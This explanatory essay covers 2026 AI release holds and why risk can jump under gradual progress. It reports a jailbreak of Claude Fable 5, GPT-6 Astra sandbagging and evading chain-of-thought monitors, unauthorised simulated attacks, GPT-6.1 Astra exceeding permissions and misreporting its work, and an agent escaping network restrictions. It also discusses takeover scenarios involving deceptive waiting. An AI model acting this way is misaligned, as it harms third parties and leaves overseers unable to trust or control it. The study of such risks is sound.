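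Anthropic repeated the arrangement on 1 September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Fable 5.1 refuses high-risk requests in cybersecurity and life science or passes them to a Claude Opus model, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes these safeguards for vetted defenders and researchers. Because the public version relies on blocking requests and the restricted one on vetting users, Anthropic did not have to choose one release date for all of the model's abilities.

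By late November, Anthropic had replaced both with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again the same model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that security teams and life scientists can apply for access through two verification programmes, and that the company keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, a gap that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. The safety tax on such tasks is therefore under one percentage point. It is much higher for an unverified security researcher, because Fable's safeguards block or limit the work that person wants done.

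### The suspension of Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* notes that this included Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

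The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work.

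This marginal-risk argument is convincing about the bypass that Amazon found, but less convincing about bypasses that nobody has found yet. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a government with a stricter risk limit could accept all of Anthropic's test results and still want the model off the market.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its suspension, with changed safeguards and the same underlying model.

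The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic has since started drafting a rating system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. The Amazon bypass would presumably score low on the first measure.

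### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training, so that staff could interrupt risky actions.

OpenAI was also cautious because, in July 2026, agents it was testing had harmed Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training. The company paused some of its most advanced training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks and delayed a large training run for future versions until 28 August.

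By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was over the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI therefore had to guard against both users who wanted to attack somebody and harmful actions by the model that nobody had asked for.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse misuse more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This would not be enough by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

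To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and a tempting but forbidden way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 percent of tests that simulated the original setting, and Astra never did. By the rule of three, no failures in 100 tests would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 3 percent. OpenAI added monitors that stop the model if they detect unauthorised behaviour.

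Those monitors partly depend on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that reading it has become less reliable. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI released the model anyway, mainly because its other tests suggested that Astra was less likely to break rules in the first place.

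The release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Selected organisations got access first. Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Business customers and Pro subscribers followed a day later. Only a small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity functions. Defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned other users that its checks might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

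### GPT-6.1 Astra and Meta's Muse

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but announced in late September that it would not. The model was better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the work is done. But it sometimes carried on without asking for permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. It was also less reliable than its predecessor in describing what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

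The improvement and the fault may be closely related, because training a model to persist can also encourage it to treat its employer's limits as obstacles. The risk from malfunction then rises with capability. For example, an agent that can't open a file it needs for a report shouldn't give up at once, but it exceeds its permissions if it opens the file with a colleague's password.

OpenAI planned to find out what had gone wrong and keep improving the underlying model. On 17 November, 50 days after news of the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

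That is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to reject GPT-6.1. The new model may be much better than the rejected one, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra can't show that. OpenAI also found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted its refusals in response. GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes good test results harder to trust. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground.

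In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. An example of a company voluntarily holding back a model helped his argument, so his remark is weaker evidence than a published test result.

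### The decisions compared

The table lists the decisions by date. A dash means that there was no such change or period, or that Zuckerberg's statement is too general to show whether there was one.

| System | Main concern | What changed | Length of hold | Who got access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fake news, spam, impersonation | Monitoring for misuse | 9 months | Everyone, one size at a time | Access narrowed, then opened |
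| GPT-4 | Harmful answers | Alignment training | About 7 months | Bing users first, then OpenAI's customers | Safeguards added |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Finding and exploiting software flaws | — | No general release | Glasswing partners | Access narrowed |
| Claude Fable 5, after launch | A way around its safeguards | New classifier | 19 days | General public again | System withheld, then safeguards added |
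| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Misuse in cybersecurity and biology | Two levels of safeguards | — | Public for Fable, vetted organisations for Mythos | Safeguards added, access to full abilities narrowed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks by users or by the model itself | Refusal training, monitoring, account checks | 27 days from first warning | Customers; a few testers for advanced cyber work | Safeguards added, access to cyber functions narrowed |
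| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeding its authority, misreporting its work | Further work on the underlying model | No release; successor after 50 days | No customers | System withheld |
| Meta's Muse | Safety and security | — | — | — | System withheld for a time |

The holds of 19 and 27 days make the unsafe interval look shorter than it was. OpenAI's 27 days are counted from its announcement rather than from the day Astra became good enough to use. The developers also ended most of these holds without making the dangerous function safe for everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI blocked it for the public and released the rest of the model. For an unverified member of the public who wants the strongest hacking abilities of a Mythos model, the interval began no later than April and had still not ended in late November, more than seven months later.

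GPT-6.1 Astra was different because its problem, a tendency to exceed instructions, may appear in any long task, from bookkeeping to programming. A classifier can send questions about hacking to a weaker model, but OpenAI could not confine this problem to one subject. It could have offered the model without tools or only for short tasks, but that would have removed most of the model's value, because it was meant for long, complex work with little supervision.

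### Other reasons for delay

Companies also have reasons besides safety to release a model late or to only a few customers. The largest models use a lot of scarce computing power, and warning that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises how capable it is.

Some limits on access look more like rationing than safety measures. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, then had to buy credits. An attacker could stay within the allowance or buy credits, so computing supply and price seem to explain the limits better than safety does.

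The same applies to GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT, which OpenAI introduced in late November for paid plans only. A subscription fee does little to keep out a determined criminal. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* contrasts the paid-only release with the launch of GPT-6 in October, when all 1.2 billion ChatGPT users got the new model.

It can also be hard for outsiders to tell whether safety precautions or a shortage of computing power slowed a launch. OpenAI monitors all uses of GPT-6 Astra that involve tools, and says this takes significant computing power. Processors that run monitors can't serve customers, so a safeguard may slow a launch by making computing power scarcer.

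Marketing may explain why Anthropic publicised Mythos Preview so heavily, but it is a weaker explanation for the restrictions. A company could announce a dangerous new ability and then sell it, and OpenAI came close to doing this with Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" two days after the company rated it Critical. Anthropic has instead kept the strongest functions from the public through several versions, which must have cost it some sales.

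Marketing is a poor explanation for OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1. News that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor came out the day before OpenAI's developer conference, where a new flagship would have been welcome. But OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to withhold it, since customers don't want an agent that misreports its work.

Competition could also have influenced when the hold ended. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) points out that GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, though it doesn't show that it lowered its standard.

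The suspension of Fable 5 is the only case in which the developer's commercial motives can't explain the delay, because Anthropic wanted to keep selling the model and the government overruled it.

### What outsiders checked

Outsiders tested some of these claims. Amazon's researchers found the bypass in Fable 5 that led to its suspension. The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but this account is secondhand. Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same work is easier to verify, because other researchers can run the tasks on several available models.

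OpenAI gave outside testers access to GPT-6 Astra before release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research. Astra also found two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI is reporting to the software's maintainers. The maintainers can confirm whether the flaws are real, which makes Astra's abilities easier to verify than its good behaviour.

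AISI's results on whether Astra stays within its authority are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. OpenAI had reported that Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to do so. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* gives the rates as 29.2 percent of runs for Astra and 6.3 percent for Sol.

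Both results could be correct. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers and counted completed attacks, so its figures partly reflect Astra's skill and don't describe what customers would see. But Astra got a perfect score on OpenAI's test and still attacked targets outside its assignment in more than a quarter of AISI's runs. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how Astra behaves in situations that OpenAI did not test.

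There is less outside evidence about GPT-6.1 than about OpenAI's other recent models. The public account of its faults comes from OpenAI's own staff. The admission is believable because it reflects badly on the company. But outsiders don't have access to the model, so they can't repeat the tests, judge whether the fault was serious enough to justify withholding the model, or check whether GPT-6.2 corrected the fault.

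### Harm before release

The date of public release is a poor guide to when a system starts to pose a risk. The July incident at OpenAI happened during testing, and Fortune (2026) reports that one of the models that played a key role had not been released. OpenAI has since deactivated that model. The company did not learn of the incident for a week, which is one reason it later increased monitoring of its agents.

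Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards it was using for customers at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company could have controlled its agents during testing but did not apply those safeguards. Testers often switch safeguards off to see what a model can do, so a dangerous model may be less tightly controlled while its developer tests it for danger than after it goes on sale.

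Hiring an outside tester doesn't remove the problem. According to an article on the website of US Representative Lieu's office, Meta had disclosed by early August that a model still in development had reached the internet and broken into another organisation's system because an independent testing company had set up the test incorrectly.

OpenAI detected its next serious failure much sooner. On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, got through a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then paused training and the use of tools for its most capable models, and resumed training only after cutting off their internet access.

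Withholding a model from customers may protect the public from misuse, but it doesn't remove the dangers of internal use described earlier. OpenAI kept working on the model behind GPT-6.1 after cancelling its release. A long hold can also affect how suddenly risk rises later.

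## How gradual progress can bring a sudden change in risk

Even if AI improves steadily, the danger from it can stay low for years and then rise within months. A developer can plan to fix problems as they appear if it expects plenty of warning, but otherwise it has to prepare its safeguards beforehand.

Risk can jump because AI suddenly becomes much more capable. It can also jump because a developer releases a system it had been holding back, because the developer decides to accept more risk, or because a widely used system turns out to be less safe than its tests suggested.

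### A smooth score and a steep outcome

Researchers track scores, such as a chess rating, but people care more about outcomes, such as who wins. If an AI gained one IQ point a day, its intelligence would rise smoothly, but it might go fairly quickly from occasionally outwitting people to nearly always outwitting them. Those who expect sudden danger often cite chess, where computers gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades. By one account, a grandmaster who could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90 percent in 2010.

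Chess ratings use the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player who is D points ahead expects to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 382 points gives an expected score of 90 percent, and a deficit of 382 points gives 10 percent. A program therefore has to gain 763 points to go from 10 to 90 percent, which takes 15 years at 50 points a year. In ten years it would get only to 66 percent.

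The historical ratings also suggest 15 years. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs by playing them against one another. By the formula, a grandmaster rated 2,600 should score 90 percent against a program rated 2,218 and 10 percent against one rated 2,982. The association's top program passed the first of these ratings in 1993 and the second in 2008. By 2000, when the grandmaster in the story was still winning easily, the best program already had a rating of 2,607. (Games between programs are only a rough guide to results against people.)

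AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* measures a jump by the number of years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. It found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, but did find a four-year jump in 2008, when the association introduced faster hardware and a new program took the lead. Even that jump cut the expected score of a top human player, rated 2,850, against the best program from 38 percent at the end of 2007 to 10 percent a year later. Computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

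Whether the change is sudden therefore depends on how fast the score rises, and general AI might improve faster than chess programs did. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* reports that chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubles. A very rough calculation for human brains gives about 300 points per doubling in size. If computing power doubled every six months, a gain of 763 points would take between 6 and 13 years at the chess rate and about 15 months at the brain rate.

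Programming is a more recent example. In February 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was somewhat useful to programmers. Nine months later many of them thought that Claude Opus 4.5 had transformed their work, although it was an incremental improvement on earlier models. METR's success curve helps explain this. With the steepness calculated earlier for Claude Mythos Preview, each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds of success at a given task by 1.8. Raising the success rate from 10 to 90 percent takes about seven and a half doublings, or two and a half years at four months per doubling. At that pace, an agent that succeeded at a task 30 percent of the time would succeed about 62 percent of the time nine months later.

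Gradual improvement can make a useless agent worth using. Suppose a task takes a programmer an hour, and checking the agent's attempt takes 24 minutes. On average, using the agent wastes six minutes per task if it succeeds 30 percent of the time, but saves about 13 minutes if it succeeds 62 percent of the time. The agent has then crossed the capability threshold, so many people may start using it at about the same time. Criminals could adopt a hacking tool just as quickly once it started to save them effort.

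A stronger kind of threshold occurs when a process's output feeds back into it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that building superhuman AI with current methods would kill everyone. Its online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, uses the example of a nuclear chain reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons. After about 1,000 generations, the neutrons have died out if each produces 0.99 new ones on average, but have grown to about 21 million if each produces 1.01. A little more uranium is enough to raise the average from 0.99 to 1.01, with no change in the underlying physics.

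AI that builds better AI could have a threshold like the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. The supplement also points out that human brains are very similar to chimpanzee brains, only three or four times larger, yet humans went to the moon. The chain reaction comparison shows that a threshold for AI is possible, but it doesn't show that one is near. Physicists can calculate when a chain reaction will sustain itself, while the supplement acknowledges that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are.

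The philosopher Will MacAskill gave a more moderate estimate in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, it will produce three to five years of progress in one year. At that rate, the improvement from 10 to 90 percent on METR's curve would take six to ten months instead of 30.

### Several abilities needed together

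A catastrophe might require several abilities at once. An AI that could design a virus would be less dangerous if it couldn't also escape its developer's control and persuade somebody to make the virus. Suppose a plan needs four independent abilities, each of which works half the time. The plan then succeeds 6 percent of the time (0.5^4). If each ability improves until it works 90 percent of the time, the plan succeeds 66 percent of the time, which is more than ten times as often, even though each ability's success rate has less than doubled.

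Risk can also change suddenly when one lagging ability catches up. If three abilities already work 95 percent of the time and the fourth rises from 5 to 90 percent, the plan's chance of success goes from 4 to 77 percent. While one ability lags, people have time to study the others separately, but the others also have time to improve. The book's supplement suggests that poor long-term memory could be holding AI back in this way, and that fixing it would suddenly make a system's other skills much more useful.

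However, combining abilities makes the rise less abrupt than these figures suggest. The plan has a 10 percent chance of success when each ability is at 56 percent, and a 90 percent chance when each is at 97 percent. Those levels are 586 Elo points apart, compared with 763 for a single ability going from 10 to 90 percent. Four abilities that improve together therefore take about three quarters as long as one to cross the range. If they improve at different times, the last one mostly determines the pace. AI Impacts similarly expects that combining many narrow skills, each progressing gradually, would probably not make general performance change much faster.

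The danger is hard to notice early. If an attack requires four abilities and each works half the time, the whole attack still fails 15 times out of 16. A developer that tested only for complete attacks might think its model was harmless. Testing each ability separately, as companies do with their danger thresholds, gives more warning but misses any ability that nobody thought to test.

The result also depends on the assumption that the four abilities succeed or fail independently. They may all depend on general intelligence, so they could succeed and fail together. If they always did, the plan would work half the time when each ability worked half the time, and its chance of success would rise no faster than a single ability's. An AI could also get help from people with whatever it was bad at. In both cases the danger would begin earlier but rise less steeply.

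A low success rate isn't safe if an AI can keep trying. Ten independent attempts, each with a 6 percent chance of success, give it a 46 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But each failure also gives people a chance to catch it, unless it can fail unnoticed.

### Release after a long hold

Progress that is gradual inside a company can look sudden to everyone else. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. The best score on it has been rising by about 15 points a year. If a developer waited eight months between releases and then released its newest model, its customers would see a jump of 10 points. The largest jump between successive record-setting models in Epoch's 2026 table is about 6 points.

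Delay makes the step bigger only when the developer skips the models in between. If a developer releases every model eight months after finishing it, the public sees steps of the usual size. A rival can make a large step smaller by releasing a model of its own during the delay.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding models back can increase the risk of an AI takeover, because the decisive moment may come before release. A company first uses a model internally to help build a more capable successor. If the first model is misaligned and does all the research, it can shape the successor's goals. The company might test the successor before releasing it, but by then the successor may be able to pass the tests without being safe, influence the release decision, or escape. Competition and the system's great usefulness would also put pressure on the company to release it.

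The essay illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an AI called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December, company and government leaders are deferring to the successor. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, but the essay argues that by then it would be far too late to intervene.

A wide gap between internal and public models also gives society less time to understand what AI can do, and leaves a few people in control of the most powerful systems. Outside safety researchers have to work with older models. According to the essay, giving access to a few selected partners probably doesn't provide most of the benefits of public release. The essay recommends that companies not delay public deployment unless they also slow development and internal use. If a model can automate nearly all AI research, it suggests releasing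 the model to the public before using it for that research.

The essay's recommendations are tentative. It accepts that delay probably reduces the short-term risk that people will use AI for biological attacks or cyberattacks, but it describes the effect as unclear over roughly one to five years and probably harmful in the longer term. It also acknowledges that public models help competitors do AI research, which could speed up the whole field and may be the biggest disadvantage of releasing them.

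The concession matters because some holds are meant to reduce this short-term risk. Suppose defenders with early access halve the number of serious software flaws every four months. After an eight-month hold, only a quarter of the original flaws remain, so a 10-point step in ability might cause less damage than a smaller step would have earlier. The same hold does little against a biological weapon if nobody uses the time to improve defences.

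The essay criticises Anthropic for keeping Claude Mythos from the public after internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public model of the same class, 15 weeks later. At Epoch's rate, the frontier moves about 4 points in 15 weeks, so the delay could have added at most about that much to the jump in capability that the public saw. The criticism is therefore stronger as an argument about what companies do with models internally than as evidence of an unusual jump. Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day wait that applies to internal use, which addresses the essay's main worry more directly than a delayed release does.

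### A changed decision

The risk people face from a system can also change overnight because its developer changes its mind about deploying it. In the earlier timing example, three years of safety work bring the risk of catastrophe down to 4.5 percent, still well above the 0.9 percent that the developer would accept without competition. If a dangerous rival appears at that point, the developer becomes willing to accept a risk of about 5.1 percent and deploys at once. People then face a 4.5 percent risk from a system that is no more capable than it was the day before.

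One developer's decision to release a system can lead others to do the same. Suppose four developers each hold back a system that would have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if released. One of them releases its system, and the other three have policies that let them relax their requirements if a rival releases first. If they all follow, the total risk rises from 2 percent to almost 8 percent, perhaps within weeks. All four systems may have existed for months, so a chart of AI progress would show nothing unusual.

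A company can loosen its risk limit in practice without announcing a change. It can interpret an ambiguous test result more generously when it needs money, or accept a safeguard it would have rejected a year earlier. Thieves can also release a system by stealing its weights.

These examples exaggerate the jump if they treat an unreleased system as harmless. A company may already be using it internally, where it can cause harm or be stolen. Decisions are also easier to reverse than advances in capability, at least while the developer controls access, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5. Outsiders can sometimes anticipate a changed decision because companies publish their policies and may promise to announce exceptions.

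### A system that was less safe than it seemed

A system can pass its tests and still have an undetected fault. The damage may be small if only a few people use the system, but if millions of copies share the fault, they may all fail at the same time.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful failure each day. If the failures are independent, there are about ten a day, and a 300-day trial produces about 3,000, so the company can estimate its failure rate precisely and has plenty of examples to study. But if the copies always fail together, all 10,000 fail on an average of one day in 1,000. The average is still ten failures a day, but a 300-day trial has a 74 percent chance of producing no failures.

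After such a trial, the company might reasonably expand to a million copies. The next shared failure would affect a million users instead of 10,000. It could do more than a hundred times as much damage, because backup arrangements often depend on most other systems still working. A hospital can call in extra staff when its own drug-ordering system breaks down, but not if every hospital in the country needs them at the same time.

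*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, raises a similar worry from an optimistic viewpoint. Barak expects progress to be continuous, but he agrees that if AI models became deeply integrated into infrastructure and all suddenly acted maliciously, they could do enormous damage, possibly including human extinction. He hopes that researchers will have strong ways to measure, monitor and predict the risks by then.

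Copies of one model also have an advantage. If one makes a mistake, the developer can correct the fault in every copy before the others repeat it. This works well for faults that appear occasionally in individual copies. It doesn't help if a rare event, such as a date that the software handles badly, triggers the fault in every copy at once, or if a misaligned model behaves well until it has a good chance of achieving its goals.

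Using several models would reduce the chance of a shared failure, but only if they really differ. Companies train many models on similar data with similar methods, and some train new models on the output of old ones. If a hospital buys its ordering system from one company and its checking system from another, the two systems may still share a blind spot.

### Whether gradual progress gives enough warning

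In *Continuity Assumptions*, Jan Kulveit argues that many disagreements about AI safety depend on whether people expect true jumps in capability or only stretches of steep progress. If progress is continuous, there will be intermediate systems, such as one that tries to deceive people but is bad at it. Researchers can test their ideas on such a system, use it to help align a slightly stronger one, and stop training if tests show that deception is rising fast. After a true jump, they would have no such system to learn from.

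Kulveit does not think continuity makes AI safe. Even if developers aligned individual human-level systems almost perfectly, people could end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel similarly expects mild versions of a safety problem to appear before extreme ones, because fairly important AI systems will make mistakes before any system is important enough to destroy the world. He compares this with climate change, which people have not handled well despite decades of warning, but which would be much worse if it had arrived overnight.

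Safety researchers have used an imaginary restaurant system to illustrate how small failures could help developers. The system takes orders and payments, and customers discover that it gives free meals to anyone who tells it a sad story. In training, it had learned to give tips far more weight than payments, and people who get a free meal often leave a large tip. The company loses millions of dollars, withdraws the system and spends months finding the cause. Other developers then know to look for the same problem.

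OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly fits this pattern. After the Hugging Face incident, it monitored its agents more closely, and it noticed the September escape within minutes instead of a week later. But it had not learned enough from the first incident to prevent another escape.

Replying to Barak's essay, Yudkowsky writes that the important gap is between failures that people can observe and learn from, and failures that kill the observers. Safety methods have to keep working across that gap, however smoothly AI improves. Bensinger compares the problem to a general who gets one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but one day it becomes large enough for a coup. Tests of the general's loyalty before that day may not show what he will do afterwards, because he had no reason to rebel while he was sure to lose.

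Barak answers that there will be many generations of models, with growing responsibilities. To surprise everyone, they would all have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. If each generation independently had a 90 percent chance of hiding its intentions, ten generations in a row would succeed 35 percent of the time. At 50 percent each, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000. But the generations probably wouldn't be independent, because whatever allowed one to fool its developers might also help the next. Ten clean results would then be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

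A commenter on Barak's essay describes how this could go wrong if models can hide reliably once they reach capability level X, but can't take over until they reach a much higher level Y. Researchers can then catch and study only the models below X, and have to hope that what they learn still applies at Y. But models that are bad at hiding may differ in important ways from models that are good at it.

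Barak seems right that most kinds of failure will appear in mild forms first, since mild failures are already appearing. He is less convincing about a system that deliberately waits, because waiting would remove the evidence he relies on. He thinks it unlikely that a system would wait, partly because an early model would have to leave the takeover to a later one. The early model might do that if it shared the later model's goals or expected to fail on its own.

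Continuity also helps little if progress is too fast. A commenter on Kulveit's essay asks how an AI that goes from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours differs in practice from a true jump. Kulveit replies that developers control the training and could stop it partway, provided their monitoring is fast enough. The commenter doubts that developers facing competition would be able to stop, even if the change took a year or two.

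The speed of the change therefore matters relative to the time people need to respond. Suppose developers need six months to notice a new kind of failure, find its cause and correct their training methods. If a dangerous ability takes 30 months to go from 10 to 90 percent, they have time for five rounds of correction. If AI research speeds up fivefold but the correction work does not, the same rise takes six months, which leaves time for only one round.

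MacAskill sees a 10 to 20 percent chance of a much larger burst of progress than his best guess, and he wants ways to slow it down. But he leans slightly towards thinking that faster progress now is good, because society would recognize the danger earlier and a shortage of computing power would limit how far the burst could go. He puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 10 percent.

Bensinger is far more pessimistic and thinks slower progress would hardly improve the odds, because companies tend to patch each failure with little effort and move on. He also notes that people who predict gradual progress aren't certain of it. Paul Christiano, who did much to popularise the idea, gave a 30 percent chance of a fast takeoff in 2018. In 2022 he said he might raise that to 50 percent if he lost a bet about AI's progress in mathematics, and he later lost it.

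### Telling the jumps apart

A jump in capability means the best system can suddenly do much more than the earlier trend predicted. A jump in deployment means many more people use a system, many more copies of it run, or it gets much wider permissions. A jump in risk means the expected harm rises, which can happen because capability or deployment jumps, or because a safeguard stops working. A jump in harm is different from all three. In the example of the 10,000 agents, the risk is the same every day, but nearly all the harm comes on one day in 1,000.

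| What jumped | What to look for | What might be mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on an unchanged test rise far above the trend, when plotted by the date a model finished training | A long hold, which makes scores jump when plotted by release date |
| Deployment | Users, copies or permissions increase sharply while the model stays the same | A more capable model that attracts users because it has just become worth using |
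| Risk | Expected harm rises, as estimated from tests of the whole system and the number of people exposed | An old danger that somebody has only just discovered |

Retesting an old model can show whether a danger is new. If the old model fails a test that nobody had tried before, the danger was already there and people have only just discovered it. If the old model passes and its successor fails, the successor is probably more dangerous, provided the testers put as much effort into both and neither model recognises the test. If the same model passes a test and later fails it, the testers should check whether somebody has found a way around its safeguards or given it new tools.

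Incident records also help explain a rise in total harm. If harm per million uses stays level while the number of uses grows, wider deployment explains the rise. If harm per use rises for the same model, the users or the safeguards have probably changed. If many copies fail within hours of one another, they probably share a fault, and the earlier record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

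Outsiders can't do most of this from public information. They see when a company releases a model, but often not when it finished training, when it began internal work, or how many copies ran inside the company. If developers published those dates with test scores from the same time, others could tell whether a sudden improvement was new or had been building up inside the company.
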